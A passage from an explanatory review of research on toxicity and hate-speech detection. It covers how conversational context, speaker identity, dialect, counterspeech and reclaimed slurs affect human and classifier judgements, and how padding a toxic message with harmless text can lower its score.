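Xenos and colleagues took a larger sample of 10,000 random posts from Civil Comments and had five new people rate each one, this time with the parent comment shown. The yes-or-no label changed for 5.3% of posts, almost exactly the Wikipedia figure. The share of raters who called the post toxic changed for 34% of posts, but some of these changes were unavoidable because the number of raters differed. By the team's count, each post originally had ten raters, and five raters cannot produce a share of one in ten.

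The parent comment mostly made posts on the news sites look less toxic, whereas on Wikipedia it had mostly made them look more toxic. The share of raters who called a news-site post toxic fell for 24% of posts and rose for 10%. One parent comment complained that "they" had ruined their own country's environment and were now coming to do the same here. A reader replied "Do all Chinese look alike to you?" and accused the other person of bigotry. When raters saw only the reply, 70% called it toxic, but nobody did after reading the parent. The reply was counterspeech, which condemns a hateful remark. Context had the opposite effect on "oh Chuckie you are such a tattle tale", which 37% of raters called toxic when they saw it alone and 80% when they saw that it answered a jibe about being predictable.

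Xenos and colleagues then trained models to predict from a post's text how much its rating would shift once raters saw the parent. The best used BERT, a Google language model that developers can adapt to a task with fairly few labelled examples. It identified context-dependent posts with an AUC of 0.80. In preliminary tests, the model did no better when also given the parent. The team's explanation is that a reply such as "NO!!" already shows that context is missing.

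To test the model, the team used it to find the 250 posts in the rest of Civil Comments most likely to depend on context, then had new raters judge them with the parent comment. Of these, 99 were context-dependent, compared with 43 of 250 random posts. The 17% rate among random posts is higher than 5.3% because the team counted any shift larger than the two groups' combined standard errors, whether or not it changed the majority verdict. Some posts would exceed that threshold by chance. Even so, a site could use such a model to choose which comments its moderators should read in the thread, and researchers could use it to collect training data in which context matters more often.

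### Tweets in their threads

The largest shift in one direction was on Twitter, where annotators judged 18% of tweets abusive without context and 10% with it. For *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021) took 8,018 tweets from an existing collection that was not built by searching for offensive words, keeping only tweets that were still online and replied to at least one earlier tweet. Abusive tweets had disappeared more often than others, so the worst cases are probably under-represented. The same pool of workers judged the tweets twice, about three months apart, once with all the earlier tweets that the team could retrieve and once without.

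Swearing explains much of the fall in abusive labels when raters see the thread. In one example, a user asks for luck before an angry phone call, and another replies by playing the person on the other end, who swears and hangs up. The reply seems hostile without the first message. Menini and colleagues measured the correlation between swear words and the abusive label using the phi coefficient, which applies to two yes-or-no variables. It was 0.77 for labels made without context and 0.39 for labels made with it, so raters relied heavily on swear words when they couldn't see the thread.

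Menini and colleagues also report that raters found fewer tweets abusive when the context was longer: 12% with one earlier tweet, 10% with two to five, and 6% with more. Part of this pattern arises because tweets in longer threads were milder to begin with. When raters saw the same tweets alone, they found 20%, 18% and 14% abusive. But the proportional fall from adding context also grew with its length, from 42% to 56%, which suggests that the extra messages lowered the share somewhat.

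Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia (2021), in *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations*, re-examined the 1,070 tweets whose label had changed, about 13% of the total. Most of these changes (81%) were from abusive to harmless. One of the three researchers read all the tweets and judged that context was needed in 55%, the label made without context was wrong in 21%, the label made with context was wrong in 10%, and the tweet was unclear either way in 14%. This is one person's reading, but it gives a rare estimate of how many changed labels reflect context and how many reflect careless or arbitrary rating.

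Two people who judged the same tweet in context disagreed about 14% of the time. At that rate, two panels of three could differ by chance on as many as 14% of tweets, enough to account for all 1,070 changes. But chance could not explain why the changes went mainly in one direction, with abusive labels falling by 672 overall, or 8% of the tweets. That is a rough minimum for the number of tweets whose labels changed because of the thread, or because of something else that differed between the two rounds. The rereading gave a similar figure of about 590 tweets (55% of the changes), or 7% of the total.

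### Comments chosen for their hate words

Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022), in *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, report the highest rate of change, with 38% of replies labelled differently when workers saw the parent comment. They collected 6,846 pairs of a parent comment and a reply from Reddit, in which at least one of the two contained a word from a list of slurs and insults. Separate groups of workers labelled the reply as hate, counterspeech or neutral, with or without the parent.

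Counterspeech was especially hard to recognize without the parent. Of the replies that raters labelled counterspeech when they saw the parent, raters who didn't see it labelled only 26% as counterspeech, 55% as neutral and 19% as hate. "You're a sick person" reads as an attack on its own, but it answered a remark about incest pornography, and raters who saw that remark took the reply as a rebuke.

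A label can change in more ways when there are three options than when there are two. If we count only whether the label was hate, Yu and colleagues' percentages imply that about 21% of replies changed. The table compares the four studies using two labels in this way. Its last column counts only comments that at least one of the two groups called toxic, abusive or hateful, and its figures for tweets and Reddit are calculated from the published totals.

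| Study | Sample | Raters saw | Changed, all comments | Changed, comments either group flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues | 250 random Wikipedia comments | Parent and title | 5% | 65% |
| Xenos and colleagues | 10,000 random news comments | Parent | 5% | not reported |
| Menini and colleagues | 8,018 tweets with a thread | Earlier tweets | 13% | 64% |
| Yu and colleagues | 6,846 Reddit replies, hate-word search | Parent | 21% | 57% |

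The rate at which context changes the judgement differs by a factor of four between samples when all comments are counted, but is similar when only flagged comments are counted. Much of the disagreement about how often context matters therefore comes from how many flagged comments each sample contained. In a random sample of talk-page comments, almost none would be flagged by anyone, whereas a search for hate words filters out most of these harmless comments.

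The make-up of each sample may also explain why showing context led to more toxic labels on Wikipedia and fewer on Twitter. Context can only remove a toxic label from a comment that was labelled toxic without it. Few Wikipedia talk page comments were labelled toxic without context, but many tweets were, often for friendly swearing.

The figure of about 60% overestimates how often context decides the verdict on a flagged comment, because raters disagree most about these comments. Disagreement was severe in *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* (2025), where two people labelled each of 14,604 Instagram messages with the ten preceding messages visible. They agreed 97.2% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which like Krippendorff's alpha allows for chance agreement, was only 0.112. If both flagged equally many messages, those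 figures imply that they agreed on about one in 15 of the messages that either had flagged. Panels are more consistent than single raters like these, but most of the apparent disagreement arose when both raters saw the same context.

A third is a more defensible estimate. The 590 or so tweets that really needed context are 35% of those that either round of raters called abusive. The share is similar in the Contextual Abuse Dataset, a collection of about 25,000 Reddit comments. Its trained annotators read the whole preceding thread and recorded whether it had been critical to their decision. *Graphically Speaking* (Nouri, Cointet and Clavel, 2025) reports that it was critical for a third of the abusive comments. Those comments came from 16 forums known for abuse, so the share could differ elsewhere.

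### Giving the parent to a classifier

If a third of abusive comments depend on the thread, a classifier with access to it should do better. Pavlopoulos and colleagues tested this on their two sets of 10,000 comments, using several ways of supplying the parent comment.

The simplest model was a BiLSTM, a small network that reads a text word by word in both directions and condenses it into a list of numbers. To add the parent, the team ran it through a second BiLSTM, joined the two lists and passed them to the layers that compute the score. They also built a model in which BERT read the comment and a BiLSTM read the parent, and another in which BERT read both texts together, with a marker between them. Finally, they took two models already trained on much larger collections without context, Perspective and a BERT trained on 100,000 Civil Comments, and added the parent in front of the comment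 at test time.

The team tested every model on comments that raters had judged in context, and averaged the AUC over five random splits of the data. The ± figures are standard errors. For BERT, the table shows the version that took both texts together as input. The version with a separate BiLSTM did about as well.

| Model | Training labels | AUC, comment alone | AUC, with parent |
|---|---|---|---|
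| BiLSTM | Made without context | 0.565 ± 0.014 | 0.561 ± 0.013 |
| BiLSTM | Made with context | 0.564 ± 0.015 | 0.580 ± 0.027 |
| BERT | Made without context | 0.759 ± 0.027 | 0.733 ± 0.039 |
| BERT | Made with context | 0.735 ± 0.015 | 0.735 ± 0.034 |
| BERT, Civil Comments | Made without context | 0.781 ± 0.015 | 0.817 ± 0.022 |
| Perspective | Made without context | 0.793 ± 0.029 | 0.819 ± 0.028 |

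Adding the parent comment did not consistently improve the models trained on the new data. The two models that read the parent and reply as one text improved by about 0.03, which was not statistically significant. Even a real gain of that size would not prove that they used the parent to interpret the reply. A hostile parent raises the toxicity score of the combined text, and if replies in hostile threads are more often toxic, that alone would improve the ranking.

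The experiment was unlikely to detect a modest benefit. Each test set held a fifth of the comments judged in context, including only about 30 toxic ones, so the AUC from a single split is uncertain by roughly 0.05. The training sets were also small, with about 90 toxic comments when the raters had seen the parent comment and about 35 when they had not. Only some of the 90 would have depended on the parent, and a network cannot learn to recognise sarcasm, quotation and rebuke from a few dozen cases. Pavlopoulos and colleagues also blame this scarcity. More labels made without context would not have taught a model to use the parent, because those labels do not vary with the conversation.

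Xenos and colleagues tested whether adding the parent comment helps Perspective on posts whose perceived toxicity depends on context. Over all 10,000 posts, putting the parent before the post made no visible difference to Perspective's average error. It did reduce the error among posts for which the share of annotators who called them toxic had shifted by at least 0.2 in context. This fits the idea that easy comments had hidden the gain in the overall average. However, most of the shifted posts looked milder in context, so a harmless parent would also have reduced the error just by lowering the score. Perspective's errors also grew with the size of the shift, with or without the parent.

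### Comparing scores on the same labels

Context seemed to hurt BERT's performance in Menini and colleagues' study. Its F1, averaged over the abusive and harmless classes, was 0.89 when it was given tweets alone and 0.77 when it was also given the preceding tweet. The gap remained after the team gave both data sets the same number of abusive tweets. They concluded that judging abuse in context is a harder task, and that high scores on ordinary test sets may be too optimistic.

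That conclusion is reasonable, but the two models were scored against different labels, so the scores do not show that the earlier tweets confused the model. The labels for the model that read tweets alone closely followed the presence of swear words, much more so than the labels for the model that also read the earlier tweets. Isolating the effect of the input would require testing both models on the labels made in context, and Menini and colleagues did not test a tweet-only model on those.

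Anuchitanukul and colleagues compared models with and without the earlier tweets on a corrected version of the same data, labelled in context. A BERT model that read only the tweet had an F1 of 0.403 for the toxic class, and their best model with context had 0.413. Among the tweets whose label had changed, the scores were 0.194 and 0.220. (Their text gives gains of 0.14 and 0.17, but their table of results shows 0.01 and 0.03.) So the earlier tweets helped very little on this data.

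How the model received the context mattered more than whether it received any. Combining all the earlier messages and the comment into a single text gave a lower F1 than the comment alone on seven of the team's eight test sets, sometimes by a wide margin. On one Reddit set, F1 fell from 0.80 to 0.67. Long threads exceeded BERT's length limit. Versions that encoded the context separately avoided the loss, and the best of them usually matched or slightly beat the model without context.

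Adding context helped most clearly on comments from the Contextual Abuse Dataset that annotators had marked as needing it, where F1 rose from 0.56 to 0.68. Every comment in that subset is toxic, so false positives are impossible and recall can be calculated directly from F1. The model with context detected 52% of these comments, and the model without it detected 39%. A model could achieve the same gain by flagging more comments of every kind, but this one also improved slightly on the full data set, where false positives lower the score, from 0.511 to 0.525.

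Anuchitanukul and colleagues also generated context-dependent examples, because real ones were scarce. They used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to write swearing replies to friendly tweets and toxic threads around harmless tweets, and labelled each example to fit its context. A classifier trained only on this material scored 0.449 on the tweets whose label had changed, about twice the score of one trained on real tweets. On the full test set, it scored 0.237, compared with 0.413 for the classifier trained on real tweets. It had learned that context reverses the obvious label, which context usually doesn't do. Adding only the generated threads to the real data gave small improvements on both tests.

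Yu and colleagues used a sample in which context often mattered, and they trained both of their models on labels made with the parent comment visible. Their classifier, based on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, had an average F1 over the three classes of 0.58 with the reply alone and 0.61 with the parent. The gain was largest for counterspeech, from 0.38 to 0.44. The best version reached 0.64, but it was also trained on extra comments with less reliable labels and on a data set about agreement and disagreement. With the same extra training, the reply-only model reached 0.61. The team tested significance only against the model with neither the parent nor the extra training, so their significant results combine the effects of both. Still, the version with the parent was ahead by 0.02 or 0.03 in all four set-ups.

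Among the errors that adding the parent comment fixed, 48% involved replies that lacked the necessary information on their own, 27% involved negation and 19% involved sarcasm or irony. Even the best model still had trouble with double negatives and rhetorical questions, which a longer input does not simplify.

A gain of 0.03 is typical of the wider literature. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) lists earlier experiments in which adding article titles, usernames or previous comments raised F1 by two to six points, and others in which adding context made no difference or lowered it.

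### Longer threads and newer models

The parent comment alone may be too little context. In *Toxicity Ahead*, Imran, Zita and colleagues (2025) examined 159 toxic discussions on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. All had turned toxic after a recognizable change of tone, and the first sign of trouble came a median of three comments before the first toxic one. A rater or classifier given only the parent comment would often have missed how the quarrel began.

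Nouri and colleagues built a classifier that follows the reply structure of a thread. BERT first turns each comment into a list of numbers. The network then updates each comment's numbers using learned weights and the numbers of the comments linked to it by a reply. Each round of updating carries information one reply further. The team kept only the parts of the thread that Reddit would normally display to someone writing a reply. The model worked best with three rounds, reaching an F1 of 0.76 and typically drawing on five comments. It beat both a text-only model and models that read the context as a flat sequence. This comparison is among the fairest available because the annotators had also read the thread.

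Work with large language models has so far added less to this question. *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages* (2025) found that adding a two-sentence description of the video a comment appeared under raised recall by 0.12 on average, but a description of a video is not an earlier message. Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, had a language model write a conversation around machine-written posts about eight social groups. Raters who saw the conversation were more likely to call posts about Muslims, women and Black people toxic, and less likely to call posts about the other five groups toxic. Existing moderation tools were right about 64% of the time overall and 60% on posts with a conversation. As with the tweets, the lower score was measured on different inputs and against different labels, so it does not show that the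 conversation misled the tools.

Data sets labelled in context are becoming larger. *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) contains Reddit threads in six languages. Native speakers labelled just under 3,000 comments for testing, and GPT-4o labelled another 125,000 for training. Both labelled each comment within its thread, so a model can learn from the conversation, but there is no record of how people would have judged the same words alone.

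## What errors follow when the speaker, the purpose and the addressee are unknown?

Even a full thread may not show who wrote a comment, whom it addresses or what the writer was trying to do. The philosopher J. L. Austin, who founded speech-act theory, distinguished between the words a speaker utters, the act the speaker performs in uttering them (such as warning, promising or insulting) and the effect on the listener (such as fear or amusement). A speaker can use the sentence "You are hopeless at this" to perform at least four different acts.

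| Situation | Act |
|---|---|
| A stranger answers a beginner's question on a programming forum | Insult |
| A woman comments on an old friend's photo of a burnt cake | Joke between friends |
| A teacher puts it on a list of remarks that pupils should avoid | Quotation |
| A player pastes it into a form that asks what another player wrote | Report |

The stranger and the friend use the sentence, while the teacher and the player only mention it. The words alone do not show whether a speaker is using the sentence or mentioning it.

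Some errors on counterspeech, slurs, dialect and veiled hostility occur because the classifier has no information about the speaker, purpose or addressee. Others occur even though the text makes the meaning clear, as when the classifier flags an obvious report of an insult.

### Paired tests

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck* to test classifiers on cases that a reader can judge without the conversation or other social context. They reviewed earlier research, interviewed 21 people at 16 organizations that work on online hate, and wrote 29 sets of short test cases, 18 hateful and 11 harmless. Each harmless case differs as little as possible from a hateful one, as "I love immigrants" differs from "I hate immigrants". Five trained annotators labelled every case, and the team dropped those on which fewer than four agreed with the intended label, along with others built from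 the same templates. Missing context therefore cannot explain a classifier's mistakes on the remaining 3,728 cases.

HateCheck covers abuse aimed at protected groups, which is narrower than toxicity, so in December 2020 the team tested Perspective's "identity attack" score, with a threshold of 0.5.

| What the paired tests share | Hateful cases flagged | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Swearing | 100% | 2% |
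| Negation ("[group] lives do not matter"; "No [group] deserves to die") | 96% | 96% |
| Slurs (as an attack; reclaimed by the group) | 66% | 72% |
| Dehumanizing statements (asserted; quoted and condemned) | 99% | 84% |

Perspective could distinguish hateful from harmless swearing, but it flagged cases just as often with negation as without. It flagged reclaimed slurs slightly more often than hateful ones, although the two sets contain different mixes of slurs. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, suggest that training data contains plenty of harmless swearing but little friendly use of slurs. Other HateCheck results also suggest that training data matters. Two BERT models with the same architecture, trained on different collections of tweets, correctly passed 21% and 59% of neutral statements that named a group.

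Newer systems do better, at least in English. Sabadin and colleagues ran five open systems, including three guard models (language models trained to flag unsafe text), on HateCheck and its successor in ten other languages. They measured how well each system ranked hateful statements that contain no slurs, swearing or explicit insults above harmless cases that resemble hate. In English, a conventional toxicity classifier had an AUC of 0.52, barely better than guessing, while the two larger guard models reached 0.84 and 0.87. Individual annotators scored 0.99 on a comparable measure. At their usual settings, the larger guard models still flagged 26% and 61% of the harmless English cases. In Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin script, no guard model's AUC exceeded 0.59.

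Developers built the guard models to judge requests to chatbots, not for this task. But HateCheck has been public for years and may have been in the models' training data. The researchers also have a commercial interest in the approach they recommend, because their company develops software that detects harmful behaviour rather than harmful words.

### Counterspeech

Raters often fail to recognize counterspeech when they cannot see what it answers, as the Reddit replies in the previous section showed. But some counterspeech repeats the claim it rejects, so raters can recognize it from the text alone. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested classifiers on hateful statements paired with expert-written replies. One reply says the charge that Jews are born greedy "arises from medieval stereotypes".

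Perspective's toxicity score flagged 20% of the replies and missed 37% of the hateful statements. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, flagged 9% and missed 20%. When prompted to classify whether a text used or only mentioned hateful language, GPT-4 wrongly labelled mention as use in 20% of the replies.

The team then added three things to GPT-4's instructions: a definition of use and mention with a rule that mentioning hateful language does not make a text hateful, some worked examples, and a request to reason step by step.

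| Instructions | Counterspeech wrongly flagged | Hateful statements caught |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.9% | 80.0% |
| With worked examples | 5.0% | 79.8% |
| With definition and rule | 5.4% | 79.8% |
| With all three additions | 1.6% | 77.6% |

GPT-4 received the same texts each time, so most of its errors came from how it classified them rather than from missing context. The size of the improvement is uncertain because it is based on a fall from only 23 errors to 4. But the same additions also helped on a larger set of replies to misinformation, reducing the share wrongly flagged from 10.2% to 4.2%.

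Expert-written replies are probably easier cases than ordinary counterspeech, which is often rude. According to *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024), replies identified as counterspeech in Reddit's hate forums scored about 88% higher for toxicity than replies that were neither hate nor counterspeech. Removing quoted text and replacing common slurs with neutral words barely changed the difference. Paraphrased hate would remain after these changes, so some of the high scores may still be errors. But a classifier is correct to flag a reply that calls a racist a disgusting idiot, because the reply is toxic under the usual definition even though it is also counterspeech.

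### Reclaimed slurs

A reclaimed slur is one that members of the targeted group use among themselves, out of pride or friendship. In *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) studied a related practice, "mock impoliteness", in which LGBTQ people trade insults to cope with hostility. They ran the tweets of prominent American drag queens through Perspective. According to Sabadin and colleagues' summary, a significant number of the accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Comparing whole accounts shows that the scores do not track hostility, but it does not show which tweets Perspective misjudged or whether their text could have revealed the joke.

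In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) measured how much the author's identity matters. They collected 300 social media posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, a slur for gay men (the "f-word") and a slur for women (the "b-word"). For each post, six to nine people from the relevant community said whether they would want a moderation system to report it if the author belonged to the group, and whether they would if the author was an outsider. The table gives the average gap between the share who said yes and Perspective's identity attack score.

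| Slur | Gap, author assumed to belong to the group | Gap, author assumed to be an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| n-word | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| f-word | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| b-word | 0.18 | 0.22 |

For posts containing the n-word, Perspective's scores differed from the share of raters who wanted the post reported by an average of 0.14 when the author was an outsider and 0.42 when the author was not. Perspective gives a post the same score whoever wrote it, so that share must have changed with the author by at least 0.42 − 0.14 = 0.28 on average. If both kinds of author are equally common, any score that ignores the author will therefore be wrong by at least 0.14 on average. Perspective's average error was 0.28, so no text-only classifier could have removed more than half of it.

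Knowing who wrote a sentence would not settle every case. Even when raters assumed that the author belonged to the group, they agreed little more than by chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.17 to 0.20. In interviews, they explained their judgements by referring to their family, upbringing and past experience of the word. The researchers recruited the raters through networks for people who work in AI, so they do not represent their communities. Their disagreement still shows that membership of a group does not determine a person's view.

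Large language models also have this problem. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) gave the same 300 posts to eight language models and moderation systems, mostly from 2024. The systems' agreement with the raters' majority ranged from slightly below chance to weak (Cohen's kappa −0.10 to 0.30). One moderation system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the instructions improved F1 for four of the six systems that accept instructions and lowered it for the other two.

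This comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. The raters answered assuming that the author belonged to the group, whereas the models' basic instructions, as Chance and Chang describe them, contained only the task. The raters also agreed no better than chance on whether uses of the n-word were reclaimed. A majority vote among such raters is close to random, so it would be hard for even an excellent model to match.

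### Dialect

Some slurs and swear words are ordinary speech in African American English, which also has its own grammar. According to Sabadin and colleagues, *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) found that widely used training data linked features of the dialect with toxicity, and that models trained on these data were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive. A second study that year found the same tendency in classifiers trained on five Twitter data sets.

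A gap in flagging rates may reflect differences in the tweets' content, so it does not prove bias. Sap and colleagues provide stronger evidence from an experiment. When they told raters which dialect a tweet was probably in, the raters were significantly less likely to call it offensive. The words were the same, so the information about the speaker changed the raters' judgment, although mentioning dialect may also have made them more cautious in general.

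The dialect is usually visible in the text, so a knowledgeable reader can recognize it without a profile. The labels are wrong because the raters misread the dialect, and a model that predicts those labels perfectly will repeat the mistake. This can also have effects beyond moderation. Hartmann and colleagues point out in their paper on Perspective's closure that filtering training data with such a classifier disproportionately removes text in the dialect, so the resulting language models learn less about it.

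Two recent studies found related biases in language models. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. These models matched human preferences 4% less accurately on average for texts in African American Language, and often preferred versions in mainstream white English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six openly available language models favoured standard English continuations even after text in the dialect, most strongly after double negatives such as "ain't nobody". Both studies show that the models still handle the dialect poorly, but neither measured toxicity scores, so they don't show how often current toxicity classifiers flag it.

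### Hostility without hostile words

The opposite error is to pass a hostile message because its words look harmless. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (2023) filled 237 hateful sentence templates from HateCheck with a slur, the ordinary name of a group, or a dogwhistle, a coded term that insiders understand. Perspective rated the sentences with dogwhistles as less toxic than the others, even though the rest of each sentence was just as hateful.

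*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial moderation services in 2024. Perspective missed 21% of the toxic texts from Civil Comments but 75% of those from ToxiGen, a collection of mostly machine-written hate that avoids slurs. Part of the problem was the threshold. Perspective usually scored ToxiGen's hateful texts above its harmless ones (AUC 0.83), but most of the hateful texts still scored too low to be flagged. On a collection of real posts with implied stereotypes, Perspective missed 55% and Amazon's service missed 25%. The services also tended to flag counterspeech and reclaimed slurs, so lowering their thresholds to catch veiled hate would probably cause more of these errors.

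In Sabadin and colleagues' study, the guard model PolyGuard missed only 0.7% of the veiled hate in English, but it also flagged 61% of the harmless cases.

More training data can teach a model what a dogwhistle means, but it cannot help the model classify another of Sabadin and colleagues' examples, "don't tell your mum about our chats". An older sibling might send this to a 13-year-old while planning a surprise present, and an adult stranger might send it while grooming the child for abuse. A model could distinguish the two only from the sender, the recipient and the rest of their conversation.

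### Should intent count?

A comment is usually defined as toxic if it is likely to make someone leave the discussion. This definition depends on the comment's effect and ignores the writer's intent. The people who run a forum want to keep others talking, and a careless remark can drive someone away as surely as a deliberate one. Moderators also cannot observe intent, and anyone can claim to have been joking. Röttger and colleagues left humour out of HateCheck because their interviewees and earlier research did not agree on when a joke is hateful.

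Others hold that the same words can be different acts and deserve different treatment. Gligorić and colleagues argue that counterspeech should be permissible by definition because it opposes harmful speech, and that classifiers should have explicit rules for quoted or reported language. *Lost in Moderation* treats hate speech as an act of discrimination that denies people equal rights and opportunities. Some platform rules take a similar approach. TikTok's 2023 rules, for example, banned retaliatory harassment but allowed counterspeech that did not harass.

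Hartmann and colleagues, writing about Perspective, object to defining toxicity by its effect because the same toxic comment can drive some readers away and draw others in. The effect therefore depends on the reader and is not a property of the text. They cite research in which toxic conversations on Twitter produced larger and deeper reply trees than other conversations.

This objection also shows that a classifier that ignores intent still needs context. "You are hopeless at this" may drive a beginner off a forum but is unlikely to drive away the old friend with the burnt cake. To predict the effect, a classifier needs information about the addressee and the other readers, just as it needs information about the writer to judge intent.

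Judging a message by the speaker's intent and judging it by its effect on readers lead to different verdicts only when one is harmful and the other is not. Someone who quotes a slur in full to condemn it may still distress readers, and Gligorić and colleagues note that people disagree about whether this is acceptable when a milder form is available. Conversely, a groomer's friendly request for secrecy might not make the child want to leave the conversation, so a toxicity score based on effect could be low even though the request is dangerous.

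A comment's effect on readers matters most when a site decides whether to hide it, since readers see the comment but not the writer's reasons. The writer's intent matters more when the site decides whether to ban the writer, because a ban holds them responsible for an offence.

Some recent instructions for language models, such as the toxicity policy in *Jagged Judges* (2026), tell the model to weigh a statement's "intent and likely effect". The policy exempts direct quotes for analysis, academic discussion and genuine questions. It does not specify whether intent or effect should prevail when they conflict. The accompanying prompt gives the model only the policy and the text, so the model has to guess the intent from the words.

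### Telling the classifier who is speaking

Hartmann and colleagues propose that Perspective's successors accept information about the speaker and target, which would address part of this gap. A classifier could then treat the sibling's message differently from the stranger's. It could also judge n-word posts by group members and outsiders differently, as the raters did, but the raters' disagreement about posts by members would remain.

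Giving a classifier data about authors can also create a new shortcut. *Lost in Moderation* cites an analysis of a well-known hate speech data set in which a single author wrote 70% of the sexist tweets and a single author wrote 90% of the racist ones. A classifier trained on these data with the author's name as input could score well by recognizing the names and ignoring the text of the tweets. It would then flag harmless tweets by the same people and miss hateful ones by anyone else.

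A speaker's race or sexual orientation can help show whether a slur is reclaimed, but this information is sensitive and most sites do not have it. They would have to ask users or infer it from names, photographs, contacts or writing style. Asking creates a record that could expose someone who has not come out. Inference is profiling, and its mistakes could harm the people it is meant to protect. For example, if the system took a Black user for white, it might remove posts that it would otherwise have allowed. Sabadin and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with reading whole conversations, which exposes more ordinary private speech to analysis.

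If the site relies on what users report about themselves, some will lie. Suppose, with invented numbers, that members of a group write 700 posts containing a slur, 35 of them hostile, and outsiders write 300, 240 of them hostile. If the text gives no further clue, a text-only classifier makes the fewest errors by passing all 1,000 posts, which misses the 275 hostile ones. A classifier that flags only posts by outsiders makes 95 errors, because it misses 35 hostile posts and wrongly flags 60 harmless ones. Each hostile outsider post whose author claims to be a member adds another error. If this happens with 180 of the 240 hostile outsider posts, the total reaches 275 and the classifier does no better than the text-only one. People who set out to harass others have the strongest reason to lie, and a site cannot easily check claims without collecting even more personal data.

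### Voice

The tone of voice in a recording may help distinguish a joke from an insult even when the speaker is unknown. Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias*, tested this on 1,954 English and Spanish audio clips. Three annotators per language listened to each clip, marked whether it was toxic and noted any social groups it mentioned. They could also answer "cannot say", for instance when the answer depended on the speaker or audience.

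The most informative comparison is between two versions of the MuTOX classifier. Both were trained on speech and text, but when judging a clip, one received the audio and the other only an automatic transcript. The audio version had a lower false-positive rate on clips that mentioned groups than on other clips, while the transcript version had a higher one. The audio version also flagged none of the clips that annotators could not decide or agree on. About a fifth of the transcripts contained mistakes, but correcting them hardly changed the false-positive rates on group mentions, so transcription errors were not the main cause of these false positives.

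The other results make the benefit of sound less clear. The version with sound had the lowest F1 of the four systems, so it may have a low false-positive rate partly because it flags fewer clips. Detoxify, which reads only text, also flagged none of the undecided clips and had a lower false-positive rate when clips mentioned groups. Even with sound, MuTOX wrongly flagged clips that mentioned Black or white people more often than clips that mentioned no group.

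Voice data also brings back some of the problems of author data. A recording can identify the speaker, and an accent can suggest where they come from. Bell and colleagues cite evidence that the models used to process speech have biases related to accent, age and nationality. A classifier that uses tone could therefore penalize people for how they sound, much as text classifiers penalize African American English.

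## Why can harmless added text lower a toxic message's score?

Adding hateful words to an ordinary text makes it hateful, but adding ordinary words to a hateful text usually leaves it hateful. Tommi Gröndahl, Luca Pajola and three colleagues noted this asymmetry in a 2018 paper, which Pajola reprints in *Hate Speech Detection* (2018), a master's thesis on the same experiments. If someone writes "You are an idiot" and adds three sentences about the weather, the message is still an insult. The exceptions are words that show the writer is only quoting or reporting the insult.

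People consider a comment toxic if it contains even one insult, and harmless only if all of it is harmless. Ordinary training doesn't account for this asymmetry. The cross-entropy penalty stays the same if you swap the two labels and replace the score *p* with 1 − *p*, so harmless words can lower a classifier's toxicity score just as toxic words can raise it. Pajola and colleagues describe classifiers as deciding by the prevalence of toxic content instead of its presence.

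Harmless added text can lower a toxic message's score by diluting the evidence of toxicity, by introducing words that the classifier associates with harmless text, or by pushing the toxic passage beyond the part of the text that the classifier processes.

### Dilution

Suppose a simple classifier gives each word a number for how strongly it suggests toxicity. It takes the mean of these numbers and subtracts 1 to get a quantity called the logit, which it converts into a score:

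score = 1 / (1 + e^(−logit))

A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5. If the five words of an insult have total evidence of 10, their mean is 2, the logit is 1 and the score is 0.73. Adding twenty neutral words, each with evidence of 0, leaves the total at 10 but lowers the mean to 10/25 = 0.4, the logit to −0.6 and the score to 0.35. A site with a threshold of 0.5 would flag the insult on its own but not the longer message that contains it.

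For a message of *n* words, the logit is 10/*n* − 1. The score falls to 0.5 at ten words, and each further neutral word lowers it by less than the one before. With 95 neutral words, the score is 0.29. It never falls below 0.27, the score this classifier gives a text with no evidence for or against toxicity.

Added text affects the score differently when the same evidence is combined in other ways. The table compares three rules, which use the mean of the words' evidence, the sum, or only the strongest word's evidence, which is 6 in this example. Each rule subtracts a constant chosen so that the insult alone scores 0.73. In the last column, the added words count slightly towards harmlessness, with evidence of −0.2 each.

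| Logit | Insult alone | With 20 neutral words | With 20 slightly harmless words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean − 1 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Sum − 9 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| Strongest word − 5 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Neutral words lower a message's score only when that score is the mean of its word scores. If the scores are summed instead, words that count as evidence of harmlessness can still lower the total sharply. If the message simply takes the score of its most toxic word, adding either kind of word doesn't lower it.

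That rule ignores how words combine, so it would flag a complaint that quotes an insult as readily as the insult itself. Pajola and colleagues suggest returning to keyword methods, since harmless words cannot cancel a keyword, but one of their own tests shows the danger of reacting to single words. They inserted a swear word into five harmless sentences, such as "Food is amazing", and Perspective's score rose to at least 0.68 for every one. A rude word, unlike a toxic passage, does not necessarily make the whole text toxic. Monotone classifiers, whose scores can never fall when text is added, and classifiers that score each passage separately are more careful versions of the same idea.

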